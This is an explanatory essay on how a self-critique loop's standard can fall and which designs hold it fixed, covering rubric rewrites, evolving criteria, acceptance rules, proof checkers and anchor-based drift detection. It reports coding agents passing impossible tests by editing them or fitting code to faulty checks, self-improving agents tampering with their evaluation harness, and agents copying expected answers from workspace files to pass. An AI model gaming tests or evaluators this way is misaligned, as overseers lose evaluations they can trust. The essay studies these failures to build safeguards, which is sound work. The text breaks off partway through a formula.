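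The final system still did well by an outside standard. It searched for proofs that could pass 64 separate checks, and experts then graded the best ones. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad completely solved and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. When the generator had not fully solved a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The verifier had therefore not become generally lenient, although 64 checks are a much stricter test than the single reading in an ordinary self-critique loop.

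## What happens when the written criteria can be changed along the way?

A critic's standard can also change because someone rewrites its criteria. Freezing the critic's weights or giving it a fresh context doesn't prevent this.

Wahi describes an early prototype in which an optimiser improved a critic's measured accuracy by deleting its rubric. The critic rated software projects from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The optimiser, a second model, rewrote the critic's instructions and kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The critic then returned text without ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the critic's earlier 4s and 5s, so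 the loop kept the empty rubric as its best version.

This critic's scores no longer depended on the project, though a chart of average scores would make it look stricter. Every project would pass at a threshold of 3 and none at a threshold of 4. Checking whether better projects received higher scores would reveal the problem, but average error can't. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the change, yet also lists it among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed, so it's unclear what stopped it.

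Deliberate attempts to improve the rubric achieved little. Over four rounds, Wahi's team tightened definitions, capped scores for known faults and added verification steps. The critic matched the reference score exactly on 46.3 per cent of 54 projects before these changes, and on 42.6 to 46.3 per cent after them. Asking for the reasoning before the score then raised agreement to 51.9 per cent with no change to the rubric.

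### Coding agents and the tests that judge them

For a coding agent, the criteria are often tests, small programs that check whether the agent's code gives the right results. An agent that can edit the tests can pass by changing them instead of fixing its code.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents pass tests that no correct program could pass. They altered tests to conflict with the task's description, then told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore broke the instructions. On SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when a single check expected the wrong result and 54 per cent when two checks contradicted each other.

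These rates also include agents that wrote code to fit the faulty check without editing the tests. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 per cent of the runs that passed, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Claude Opus 4.1 passed half of these tasks, so it edited tests in roughly two-fifths of all the contradictory tasks.

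When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate on contradictory tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent, and their success rate on the unaltered tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent. Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

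Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested newer models on impossible versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of the tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. The set-up allowed the models to edit the tests, but no passing run left an edited test behind. The models had instead fitted their code to the faulty check. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to do this cut its passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks.

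Despite these lower rates, newer models might change the tests in a large project. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks that had one wrong check, but on 76 per cent of the equivalent SWE-bench tasks.

On ordinary tasks, an edited test is weak evidence of cheating. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of work. They edited test files in 445 of the steps, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. They also removed 101 lines containing existing checks. But an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

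The risk is greater when an agent can edit the system that evaluates it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined ScientistOne, an automated research system, and published runs of four systems that rewrite their own harness, the code that runs a model, gives it tools and handles its results. A model audited each iteration for changes that could make results look better without real improvement, or that broke rules such as those on access and record-keeping. The share of iterations it flagged ranged from 18 per cent for a system called AFlow to 85 per cent for one called ADAS. In a third system, HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the flagged changes affected the evaluation of results.

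In HyperAgents and another long-running system, some changes flagged within the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An edit that weakens the evaluation can therefore still affect which versions are kept many iterations later.

The exact rates are uncertain because the auditor flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless edits planted as controls and missed a quarter of the planted tampering. If its errors were independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

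### Choosing the measure of success afterwards

A standard can also fall when someone chooses the measure of success after seeing the results, even if nobody edits a rubric or test. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) connects this to HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known". Suppose a change to a system has no real effect, and a research agent checks it on five independent measures. If each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. With 20 measures, it is 64 per cent. If the agent then presents the lucky measure as its original goal, it appears to have passed a strict test.

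*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test for a closely related problem, in which AI research systems try several models on test data and report only the most favourable results. The systems must carry out a full research project and log every trial, because a finished paper may not show how many trials came before the one it reports. The audit by Wang and colleagues flagged 29.6 per cent of ScientistOne's iterations, but that figure covers many kinds of problem, and the audit gives no separate rate for changes of success measure.

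### Why criteria sometimes need to change

Fixing every criterion in advance assumes that people know what they want before they see any answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people grading model outputs revised their criteria as they read, because some requirements became clear only from examples.

The generator invented a lonely semester and a friend named Lisa for its essay. The rubric didn't mention truth, and someone writing a rubric for college essays might not think to prohibit invented friends until an essay included one.

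The answers that reach a critic can also change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed critic may agree less with people as users bring different kinds of cases to a chatbot. They call this "judge drift", although the critic's own standard may not have changed. In one of their remedies, a model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The system compares all twelve with the current rubric on conversations that people have scored, and keeps the best. They also tested other ways of revising the critic's prompt. In their experiments, updates could restore agreement after such a shift, but no method or schedule worked best everywhere.

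Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Critic Falls Behind* that criteria should change as an agent improves. If an agent fails because it never runs its own scripts, a criterion about running them separates good runs from bad. Once the agent always runs them, the criterion no longer separates the runs, and the remaining failures have other causes.

Their system, RuHarness, improves an agent's harness while leaving the model's weights unchanged. In each round, it looks for recurring problems in failed runs and turns them into new criteria. A critic then marks every run as satisfying a criterion, violating it or falling outside its scope, without being told whether the run succeeded. The system rejects a new criterion at once if it almost never applies, if no failed run violates it, or if nearly every run does. The others go through this lifecycle:

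| State | What the criterion does | How it leaves this state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Awaits evidence that it is useful | Becomes active once its predictive value is above 0; retires after four rounds without a violation |
| Active | Can guide changes to the harness | Becomes dormant after three rounds with violations in under 5% of runs, or three rounds of applying to fewer runs; retires after three rounds with a predictive value below 0.10 |
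| Dormant | Stays under observation but guides nothing | Becomes active again if violations reach 15%; retires after four dormant rounds |
| Retired | Has no further role | Never returns |

The predictive value is

P = Pr(failure, given a violation) − Pr(failure, given that the criterion applies)

Suppose a criterion applies to 40 runs, of which 20 failed. If 15 runs violate it and 12 of those failed, P is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. After several improvements, perhaps only 10 of the 40 runs fail, and 8 violate the criterion, of which 2 fail. P is then 0.25 − 0.25, or 0, and the criterion is retired if this continues for three rounds.

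Chen and colleagues tested the system on research, office work, software repair, programming and mathematics. The table shows average percentage scores for an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B.

| Guidance for changing the harness | Tasks used during improvement | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No changes made | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| No rubric | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Fixed initial rubric | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Evolving rubric, all criteria | 59.1 | 49.0 |
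| Evolving rubric, ten highest-ranked criteria | 62.4 | 53.7 |

With the fixed rubric, the agent scored hardly any better on new tasks than before its harness changed. The full system beat it in all five areas, though by only a single task in one of them. The evidence that a fixed rubric is worse than none is weaker. The fixed rubric did better than no rubric in three areas and worse in two, with only 36 to 100 test tasks per area, and the comparison covered one model.

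RuHarness uses its criteria only to suggest changes. A new harness replaces the old one only if it scores more than 0.05 higher on separate validation tasks. The results therefore support updating a critic's advice, as ECHO did by training its critic, but they don't show that the requirements for passing should change too.

Using this lifecycle to decide what passes would be risky. A requirement that the agent consistently meets can become dormant after three rounds and be retired four rounds later. This does little harm if the requirement is only dropped from a list of suggested improvements, but if an essay critic no longer required it for a pass, a later revision could break it unnoticed. Deep research agents have regressed in a similar way, losing points they had already earned when they fixed another fault.

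### Telling a correction from a relaxation

A higher pass rate doesn't show whether the criteria were corrected or relaxed, because correcting a wrong criterion can also raise the pass rate. In one of Wahi's contract tests, the reference answer required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Removing that requirement would improve the test and also make it easier to pass.

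Scoring old answers under both versions of the criteria gives more information. Suppose a collection contains 50 good essays and 50 bad ones, with verdicts from people. The old rubric is too strict about length, and two proposed rewrites would give these results:

| Rubric | Good essays passed | Bad essays passed | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 35 | 10 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
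| First rewrite | 45 | 8 | 2.28 | −0.14 |
| Second rewrite | 45 | 30 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Under both rewrites, the critic passes ten more good essays and c falls, which means the critic is more permissive. But the first rewrite is a correction, because the critic also rejects two more bad essays, while the second is a relaxation, because it accepts 20 more bad ones.

The essays used for this comparison must be new to whoever wrote the revised text. Wahi's team tuned a critic until it matched human scores on 80 per cent of 15 projects, but it matched only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of that set, it matched about 41 per cent of the other 39. (A model had supplied the reference scores for those 39, after tuning on human scores.)

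It also matters who proposes a change and who approves it. An agent that can rewrite a test it has failed has an easy way to pass, but it may still be right that the test is faulty. The altered tests in *ImpossibleBench*, for example, were wrong. In a small pilot, Ghosh gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tasks with contradictory tests. When the prompt didn't forbid editing the tests, the model changed the contradictory one in 9 of 12 runs and said so in its report. When the prompt forbade edits and asked the model to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12. The agent can therefore report a faulty criterion without being able to change it.

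A change to the criteria made to let one particular answer pass deserves extra suspicion, but a model's stated reason for the change may not be reliable. A more practical check is to compare the old and new criteria on the other answers only. If the new criteria don't improve those verdicts, the change is probably an exception for that one answer rather than a better rule.

### An acceptance rule for revised rubrics

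*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these checks into an automatic rule. Its rubrics measure how well an agent uses "skills", which are written procedures for tasks such as auditing software. The critic checks whether the agent chose the right procedure, followed its steps in order and verified the result. A separate program, the verifier, determines whether the task succeeded.

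In each round, a model reads the critic's judgments of ten runs and proposes a small change to the rubric. The critic then applies the old and new versions to the same held-out runs, usually five, which the proposing model can't see. The new version replaces the old one only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does no worse on a set of strict checks, for example by giving credit for steps that the record of the run doesn't support.
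2. A combined measure of its quality, which includes the evidence behind its judgments and their consistency with the verifier, rises by more than 0.2.
3. At least one concrete measure improves, such as the share of key steps for which the critic finds evidence. Greater confidence on the critic's part doesn't count.
4. It doesn't edit the key steps, change the score weights, remove a category of judgment or alter the verifier's result.

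The evolved rubrics came closer to human judgment. On 50 test cases from task types not used in training, they covered 84 per cent of the key points people had listed, up from 72 per cent. Decisions made with them to accept or reject a run matched the human reference in 96 per cent of cases, up from 82 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made these comparisons using human-written references, so the figures may include some of its errors.

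The rubrics also helped in choosing training examples. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 32 per cent of the 50 test tasks after training on runs selected with the evolved rubrics, 28 per cent with the initial rubrics, and 18 per cent when the verifier alone selected the runs. The difference between the two sets of rubrics is only two tasks.

The rule could still accept a rubric that is merely more lenient. A higher average score in one category counts as a concrete improvement, so a rubric can meet the third condition just by giving more credit. The other conditions make this harder, but the held-out runs have no human verdicts, and the verifier checks only whether the task succeeded, not whether the agent followed the procedure properly. Five runs are also few enough for luck to matter, especially since the system uses held-out performance again to choose the final rubric.

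### Applying the checks

The placeholder rubric fails these checks, although nobody wrote it to let a particular project pass. The optimiser proposed it, and the loop accepted it because its average error was lower. Re-scoring old projects would have exposed it, because a library with production passwords written into its code would have received the same 3 as the best project in the set. SkillCoach's fourth condition would also have blocked it, because the rewrite removed every category of judgment.

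Adding a criterion against invented facts in the application essays would probably be a correction. A human reader could propose it after seeing Lisa, then test it on other applicants' essays that someone had already compared with the originals. If it worked, the original essays would keep their scores and the versions with invented friends would lose points. If the critic also began to penalise true details that the applicant had added later, the criterion's wording would need more work.

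Even good checks depend on correct verdicts. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-import error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent reviewing the contract correctly flagged the omission, but the critic marked this as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which made the agent agree with the labels more often. The deletion could have passed a check against held-out data with the same import error.

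## Which designs keep the standard fixed?

A developer can hold four things fixed in a self-critique loop: the wording of the criteria, the way the critic reads them, the threshold, and the authority to accept an answer. If only one is fixed, the others can still change. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, likewise treats writing explicit criteria and getting a model to apply them faithfully as separate problems.

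An answer can pass without improving because of luck, because it exploits flaws in an unchanged critic, because the critic has become more lenient, or because someone has changed the criteria. Each common safeguard prevents only some of these.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written before the draft and kept for every round | Changes to the criteria | Luck, fitting, a softer reading |
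| Critic with a fresh context | Softening caused by earlier rounds | Luck, fitting, changes to the criteria |
| Extra critic from another model family | Some flaws that the generator and its usual critic share | Luck, flaws common to both critics, softening, changes to the criteria |
| Minimum score on every criterion | A lower pass mark | Luck, fitting, inflated scores, changes to the criteria |
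| Code that can overrule the critic | Whatever the code tests for | Everything else |
| Test cases hidden from the generator | Memorised answers, some luck | Fitting and softening, if the same critic scores the hidden cases |
| Software tests or a proof checker | Softening, luck from rereading the same answer | Gaps in what they check, changes to the tests or the formal statement |

### Criteria written before the draft

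If a model writes a rubric and scores an answer in the same call, it tends to tailor the criteria to what the answer did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports this problem and addresses it by having the model write the rubric from the task alone. Some criteria still depend on what happens later. For example, an agent should buy non-organic blueberries only if the shop has no organic ones. The system marks such criteria in advance and decides after the attempt which of them apply. It may also add criteria for side effects that nobody requested, so the rubric is not completely fixed.

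A rubric written early can still be wrong. The same developers found that models often add requirements that aren't in the task. A loop that locks in such a rubric will be too strict in every round.

*RubricRefine* (2026) applies a fixed rubric to agents that write code to use software tools. The critic passes or fails each item, lists critical failures, suggests repairs and assigns a score from 1 to 10. The generator sees the rubric and fixes the critical failures first. The critic's settings leave almost no randomness in its output, so a bad program is also less likely to pass by chance when the critic rereads it.

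*RefineBench* measured how much a fixed checklist can help the generator. Without the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied every item on 31.3 per cent of tasks by the fifth turn. With the full checklist, that share rose from 29.5 per cent on the first turn to 70.7 on the second and 75.8 on the fifth. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 4.7 to 48.2 per cent. Part of this gain may come from hints, because models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and an item about whether the answer mentions a particular fact reveals that fact.

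The researchers also gave models only half of the checklist items that their answers had failed. The models handled those items well but still struggled with the others. A loop with a fixed checklist is therefore likely to improve what the list covers and little else.

The generator doesn't have to see the rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a critic read the rubric and choose one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight. In a separate call without the rubric, the critic turned those choices into comments for the generator. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points according to a stronger model. Hiding the rubric makes it harder for the generator to copy its wording, though the comments still carry some information about the critic's criteria.

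A checklist may do less to make the critic accurate. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight critics with six ways of writing checklists. They applied a checklist only where a critic's repeated judgments disagreed. When critics compared two answers, the checklists produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 pairings of critic and checklist method. When critics scored a single answer, as in most self-critique loops, the checklists produced no significant improvement. The human scores for single answers agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any critic could match them.

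### Holding the critic's reading steady

A critic that receives the same rubric in every round still has to interpret it each time, and its interpretation can change. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this "rubric execution drift" in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. Their system, RULERS, does some of the interpreting once, before scoring starts, by having a model turn the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of each score level and rules about evidence. The system then stores a hash of the result, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

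The critic marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes evidence from the text. For an essay, "vivid detail" might become the item "at least two sensory details in the main scene". Code can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the essay, but not that it is vivid. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the critic's marks to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues removed each part in turn, using GPT-4o-mini as the critic. The table shows agreement with human scores on four kinds of text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

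| Version | Essays based on sources | Summaries | Essays by English learners | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| No locked checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| No cited evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No matching to the human score distribution | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Removing the lock lowered agreement on all four, but the margins of error are too wide for any single drop to be conclusive. The experiment used older models and scored each text once. In a loop, the generator's later drafts may differ from the 200 texts used to fit the formula, which could make the conversion to human scores wrong.

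Judging each criterion in a separate call also helps. When Zhang and colleagues had critics judge all the criteria at once, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The small model Qwen2.5-3B became more permissive, especially on criteria in the first half of the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source evaluation tool, therefore makes one call per criterion by default.

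Wahi's team gained little by rewriting the instructions for a critic that rated 54 software projects. The table compares the critic's ratings with the reference scores in each round.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for server code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 0.69 |
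| 4 | Extra verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

One of the critic's mistakes suggests why the four rewrites failed. The critic noticed that a library discarded its error messages but praised this as defensive programming, so telling it to look more carefully would not help. The sixth round changed only the order of the output. Wahi argues that a model can ignore advice in a rubric but has to follow a required order.

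This is a gain of five projects over the fifth round and three over the original instructions. Wahi ran each version only once, and most of the reference scores came from a model.

Zhang and colleagues found that the opposite order, with the verdict before the explanation, worked better overall. They used critics' verdicts to train small models, and verdict-first critics produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings. These critics' verdicts were also the most accurate in five of eight settings. But this order made critics more permissive. They recognised more of the criteria that answers met but missed more of those that answers failed.

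The two results may be compatible. Wahi's critic was too lenient, so putting the reasons first could have made it stricter and brought it closer to the reference scores. The same change might make an already strict critic worse. A developer should test both orders and keep one, because switching between them during a loop could move the standard.

### A fresh context or a different model

A fresh context removes the earlier scores and praise that may have made GPT-3.5 more lenient in the essay experiment, but it doesn't necessarily help the critic find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 in the table combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported faults that matched a planted error.

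| Review | Planted errors found (%) | Reported faults that matched (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, only the work | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat only one alternative, a second review in the same session. That comparison matters for loops because a critic that stays in one conversation is repeating its review in the same session from the second round onwards. But the second review did worse partly because it produced more false alarms, so the result doesn't show that the critic had become lenient.

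Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the model may not have produced them. With that run included, the new session would also have significantly outperformed the first review in the same session. The records of the other runs contain no raw model output either, so nobody can check them fully.

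A developer also has to decide what to carry over. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots often answered just as well when one-sentence summaries replaced their own earlier replies. Full replies sometimes spread mistakes. In one chat, the model reused a setting from its earlier code in new code, where it caused a bug. The study tested models as generators, but a critic given the full history would see the same mistakes. Even a summary could do harm if it included earlier verdicts.

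A critic from another developer may catch errors that the generator's own model misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models in a second experiment on the same 30 pieces of work. With the same prompt as the fresh Claude session, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1, not significantly above Claude's 28.6. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

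Combining models helped more than replacing one with another. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The exact figures also depend on which runs are compared, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors and the main comparison included the best run.

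An outside critic makes mistakes of its own. About 9 per cent of the false alarms raised by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist. Using two critics helps only if the loop requires both to approve an answer, because a bad answer has more chances to pass if either can approve it alone. Even the best mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

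### Thresholds that high scores elsewhere can't offset

Suppose an essay scores 10 for Conventions, 9 for Style, 9 for Details and 4 for Depth. Its average is 8, so it passes a loop that requires an average of 8, but a loop that requires at least 7 on every criterion sends it back. Similarly, a program in *RubricRefine* can't get an overall score of 10 until it passes every critical item.

A fixed threshold is useful only if the critic scores consistently across rounds. If the critic becomes more lenient and gives the same shallow essay a 7 for Depth in round five, the essay passes even though the threshold hasn't changed.

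One way to keep the standard fixed is to take the scores from outside the model. In *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about documents and revise until every automatic measure reached its threshold. The measures included word overlap with the document and a separate model's check of factual consistency. They did not depend on earlier rounds of revision, so those rounds could not make them more lenient.

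But a generator can satisfy fixed measures without giving a better answer. With all the measures in use, the revised answers agreed more closely with the documents for both models on both datasets, but in three of the four comparisons they scored lower on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written answers. The revised answers contained more of the words in those human answers, which suggests that they also contained more extra text.

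### A system for building applications

Prithvi Rajasekaran's system at Anthropic combines several of these safeguards. One agent expands a request of a few sentences into a specification. The generator then builds the application in stages called sprints. Before writing code for each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For a program that lets people make retro video games, the agreement for the third sprint contained 27 pass conditions for the level editor.

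The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and inspects the database, rather than relying on the generator's account of its work. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a hard threshold, and a score below any of them sends the sprint back. In a related loop for web design, Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Rajasekaran reports that this reduced drift from round to round, but gives no measurements.

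Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent given the same request. The single agent's program had a broken play mode, in which characters ignored the player's input. The full system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much to build. This is one engineer's comparison of two runs. The full system also worked from a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

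Some faults remained, including a wall too high to jump over in one game level and bugs the evaluator missed in features it had not explored. In early runs, the evaluator also tested poorly and dismissed valid objections it had raised. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs and changing its instructions wherever its judgment differed from Rajasekaran's own. The system therefore depended on one person's standard as well as on its rules.

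The agreements prevent the pass conditions from changing to suit finished code, but the generator helps write those conditions. It could propose easy ones, and a lenient evaluator could accept them. The specification limits this only partly, because it omits technical detail by design.

A long list of hard conditions can also make a loop too strict. Suppose the critic passes each condition 95 per cent of the time when the application meets it. If its errors are independent, a faultless sprint has a 25 per cent chance of passing all 27 conditions. With a critic that is right 99 per cent of the time in such cases, the chance is 76 per cent.

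With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application after the build. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the generator can do reliably alone.

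### Who can accept a change

Wahi's system for improving an agent's instructions separates proposing, reviewing and applying a change. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can apply it. Before the Teacher sees the draft, code checks how many edits and examples it adds, whether the new instructions can still be read by the program that uses them, and whether they tell the agent to open files or run commands. The rule for applying and then keeping a change p to the instructions S is

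apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the draft passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on a set of training cases. A failed mechanical check is final, so the Teacher can't make an exception for a persuasive draft.

In about 50 iterations, the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, but lowered the pass rate once applied, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Another of the 13 was the rewrite that replaced a rubric with a placeholder. The mechanical checks also sometimes wrongly rejected drafts that had followed the models' instructions, because the instructions allowed up to three new examples per change and the code allowed at most one.

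The pass rate is a weaker safeguard when a critic helps determine it. The change that filled an agent's explanations with legal keywords made the agent no better at its task, but it would still satisfy the rule for keeping a change.

Wahi also reserves some cases at the start and never shows them to the models that diagnose faults or draft changes. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the hidden ones, the new instructions may only fit the training cases. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi presents this as good evidence of real improvement, but the rise on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases. Most other tests had four to eight hidden cases, and those with fewer than 20 cases in total had none. Hidden cases also can't reveal a flaw in the critic if the same critic scores them.

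A different safeguard catches agents that find the answers. In early tests, agents searched their workspace and copied the expected results from files they found there. They passed all 47 cases in one set, but only 68.1 per cent without access to files. Wahi discovered the cheating because the expected answer to one of the 47 cases was absurd, and no honest analysis would produce it. The system now includes such a case on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that deliberately failed this case would escape detection.

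Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, uses separate language-model graders to judge the agent's work against written criteria set by the product team. People check the graders periodically, and the company reruns another set of tests to see whether the agent can still do what it could do before. Descript uses the graders to evaluate the agent during development, not to decide when a customer's edit is finished. But a self-critique loop could use the same arrangement, with people setting the criteria and the generator unable to change them.

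### Tests and proof checkers

Ordinary code is the most stable kind of critic. A deterministic test gives the same program the same result in round one and round ten, regardless of how the generator describes its work. It can also check the outcome directly, for example by looking for a flight reservation in the database instead of relying on an agent's report that it booked one.

A stable test can still be wrong. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got a better result for the customer, but failed the test. In another set of tasks, the tests checked for a file in a location that the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic recommends writing a solution that passes the tests to prove that the task is possible. Wrong solutions might still pass, so the tests also need to be tried on examples of those. Keeping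 the tests stable also offers little protection if the generator can edit them.

Proof checkers come closest to a standard that can't fall. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted assumptions and earlier results, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. Unless the checker has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof, and extra attempts by the generator take time but don't raise the risk of a false acceptance.

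But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, which may be weaker than the one its author intended. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) can be written as "for every whole number N, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime and p − N ≥ 0." In ordinary arithmetic, the last condition means that p is at least N.

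In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 100 equals 0. The condition p − N ≥ 0 is therefore true for every p and N, and the single pair 3 and 5 proves the whole statement. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show whether there are infinitely many twin primes. Writing the condition as p ≥ N would fix the problem.

A generator that writes both the statement and the proof could succeed by weakening the statement, even by accident, or by adding the claim it needs as an assumption. To prevent this, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim, lock the statement before the proof search begins, and afterwards have Lean list the assumptions the proof used. Checking the statement still takes judgment, but only once, on a short text that the generator can't revise.

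## How can a running loop detect that its critic has moved?

Essays and research reports have no proof checker, so a loop that works on them needs another way to detect a change in its critic. Logged scores aren't enough, because better drafts and a more lenient critic both raise the average. A falling average is just as ambiguous. A team that uses a critic's scores to monitor a chatbot might withdraw a good update because the critic has become stricter, or dismiss a real fault as a problem with the critic.

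### Anchors with frozen human scores

In June 2026, Li published a method for such teams. It has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have scored. These are the anchors.
2. The critic in its original state scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
3. While the product runs, the current critic re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth ordinary answer.
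4. A running test compares the new gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if they have moved.

If the product gets worse, the critic has worse answers to judge, but the anchors and their human scores stay the same. Only a change in the critic can move the gap between its scores and the human scores on the anchors. Constant leniency doesn't set off the alarm because it is already in the baseline.

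A second test monitors the ordinary scores for a fall in quality. If only this test raises an alarm, the method attributes the problem to the product. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows within a set number of answers called the guard window, the method attributes the problem to the critic. It does so even if the product has also become worse, because scores from a changed critic are poor evidence about the product.

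### Checking at every step

If a team repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score and acts on the first alarm, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li tried this with a z-test, a standard test for a change in an average, on the most recent anchor scores. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of simulated streams where nothing had changed. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

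Li's own test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each anchor reading, bets that the critic will give higher scores relative to people than it used to. If the critic hasn't changed, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the critic has become more lenient, the gambler's money tends to grow.

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. Because this limit covers the whole game, the team can check the gambler's money after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm.

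In the formula, all scores run from 0 to 1. For each re-scored anchor, gᵢ is (critic's score − human score + 1) / 2, and g₀ is the average of this quantity for the original critic. The bet multiplies the gambler's money by

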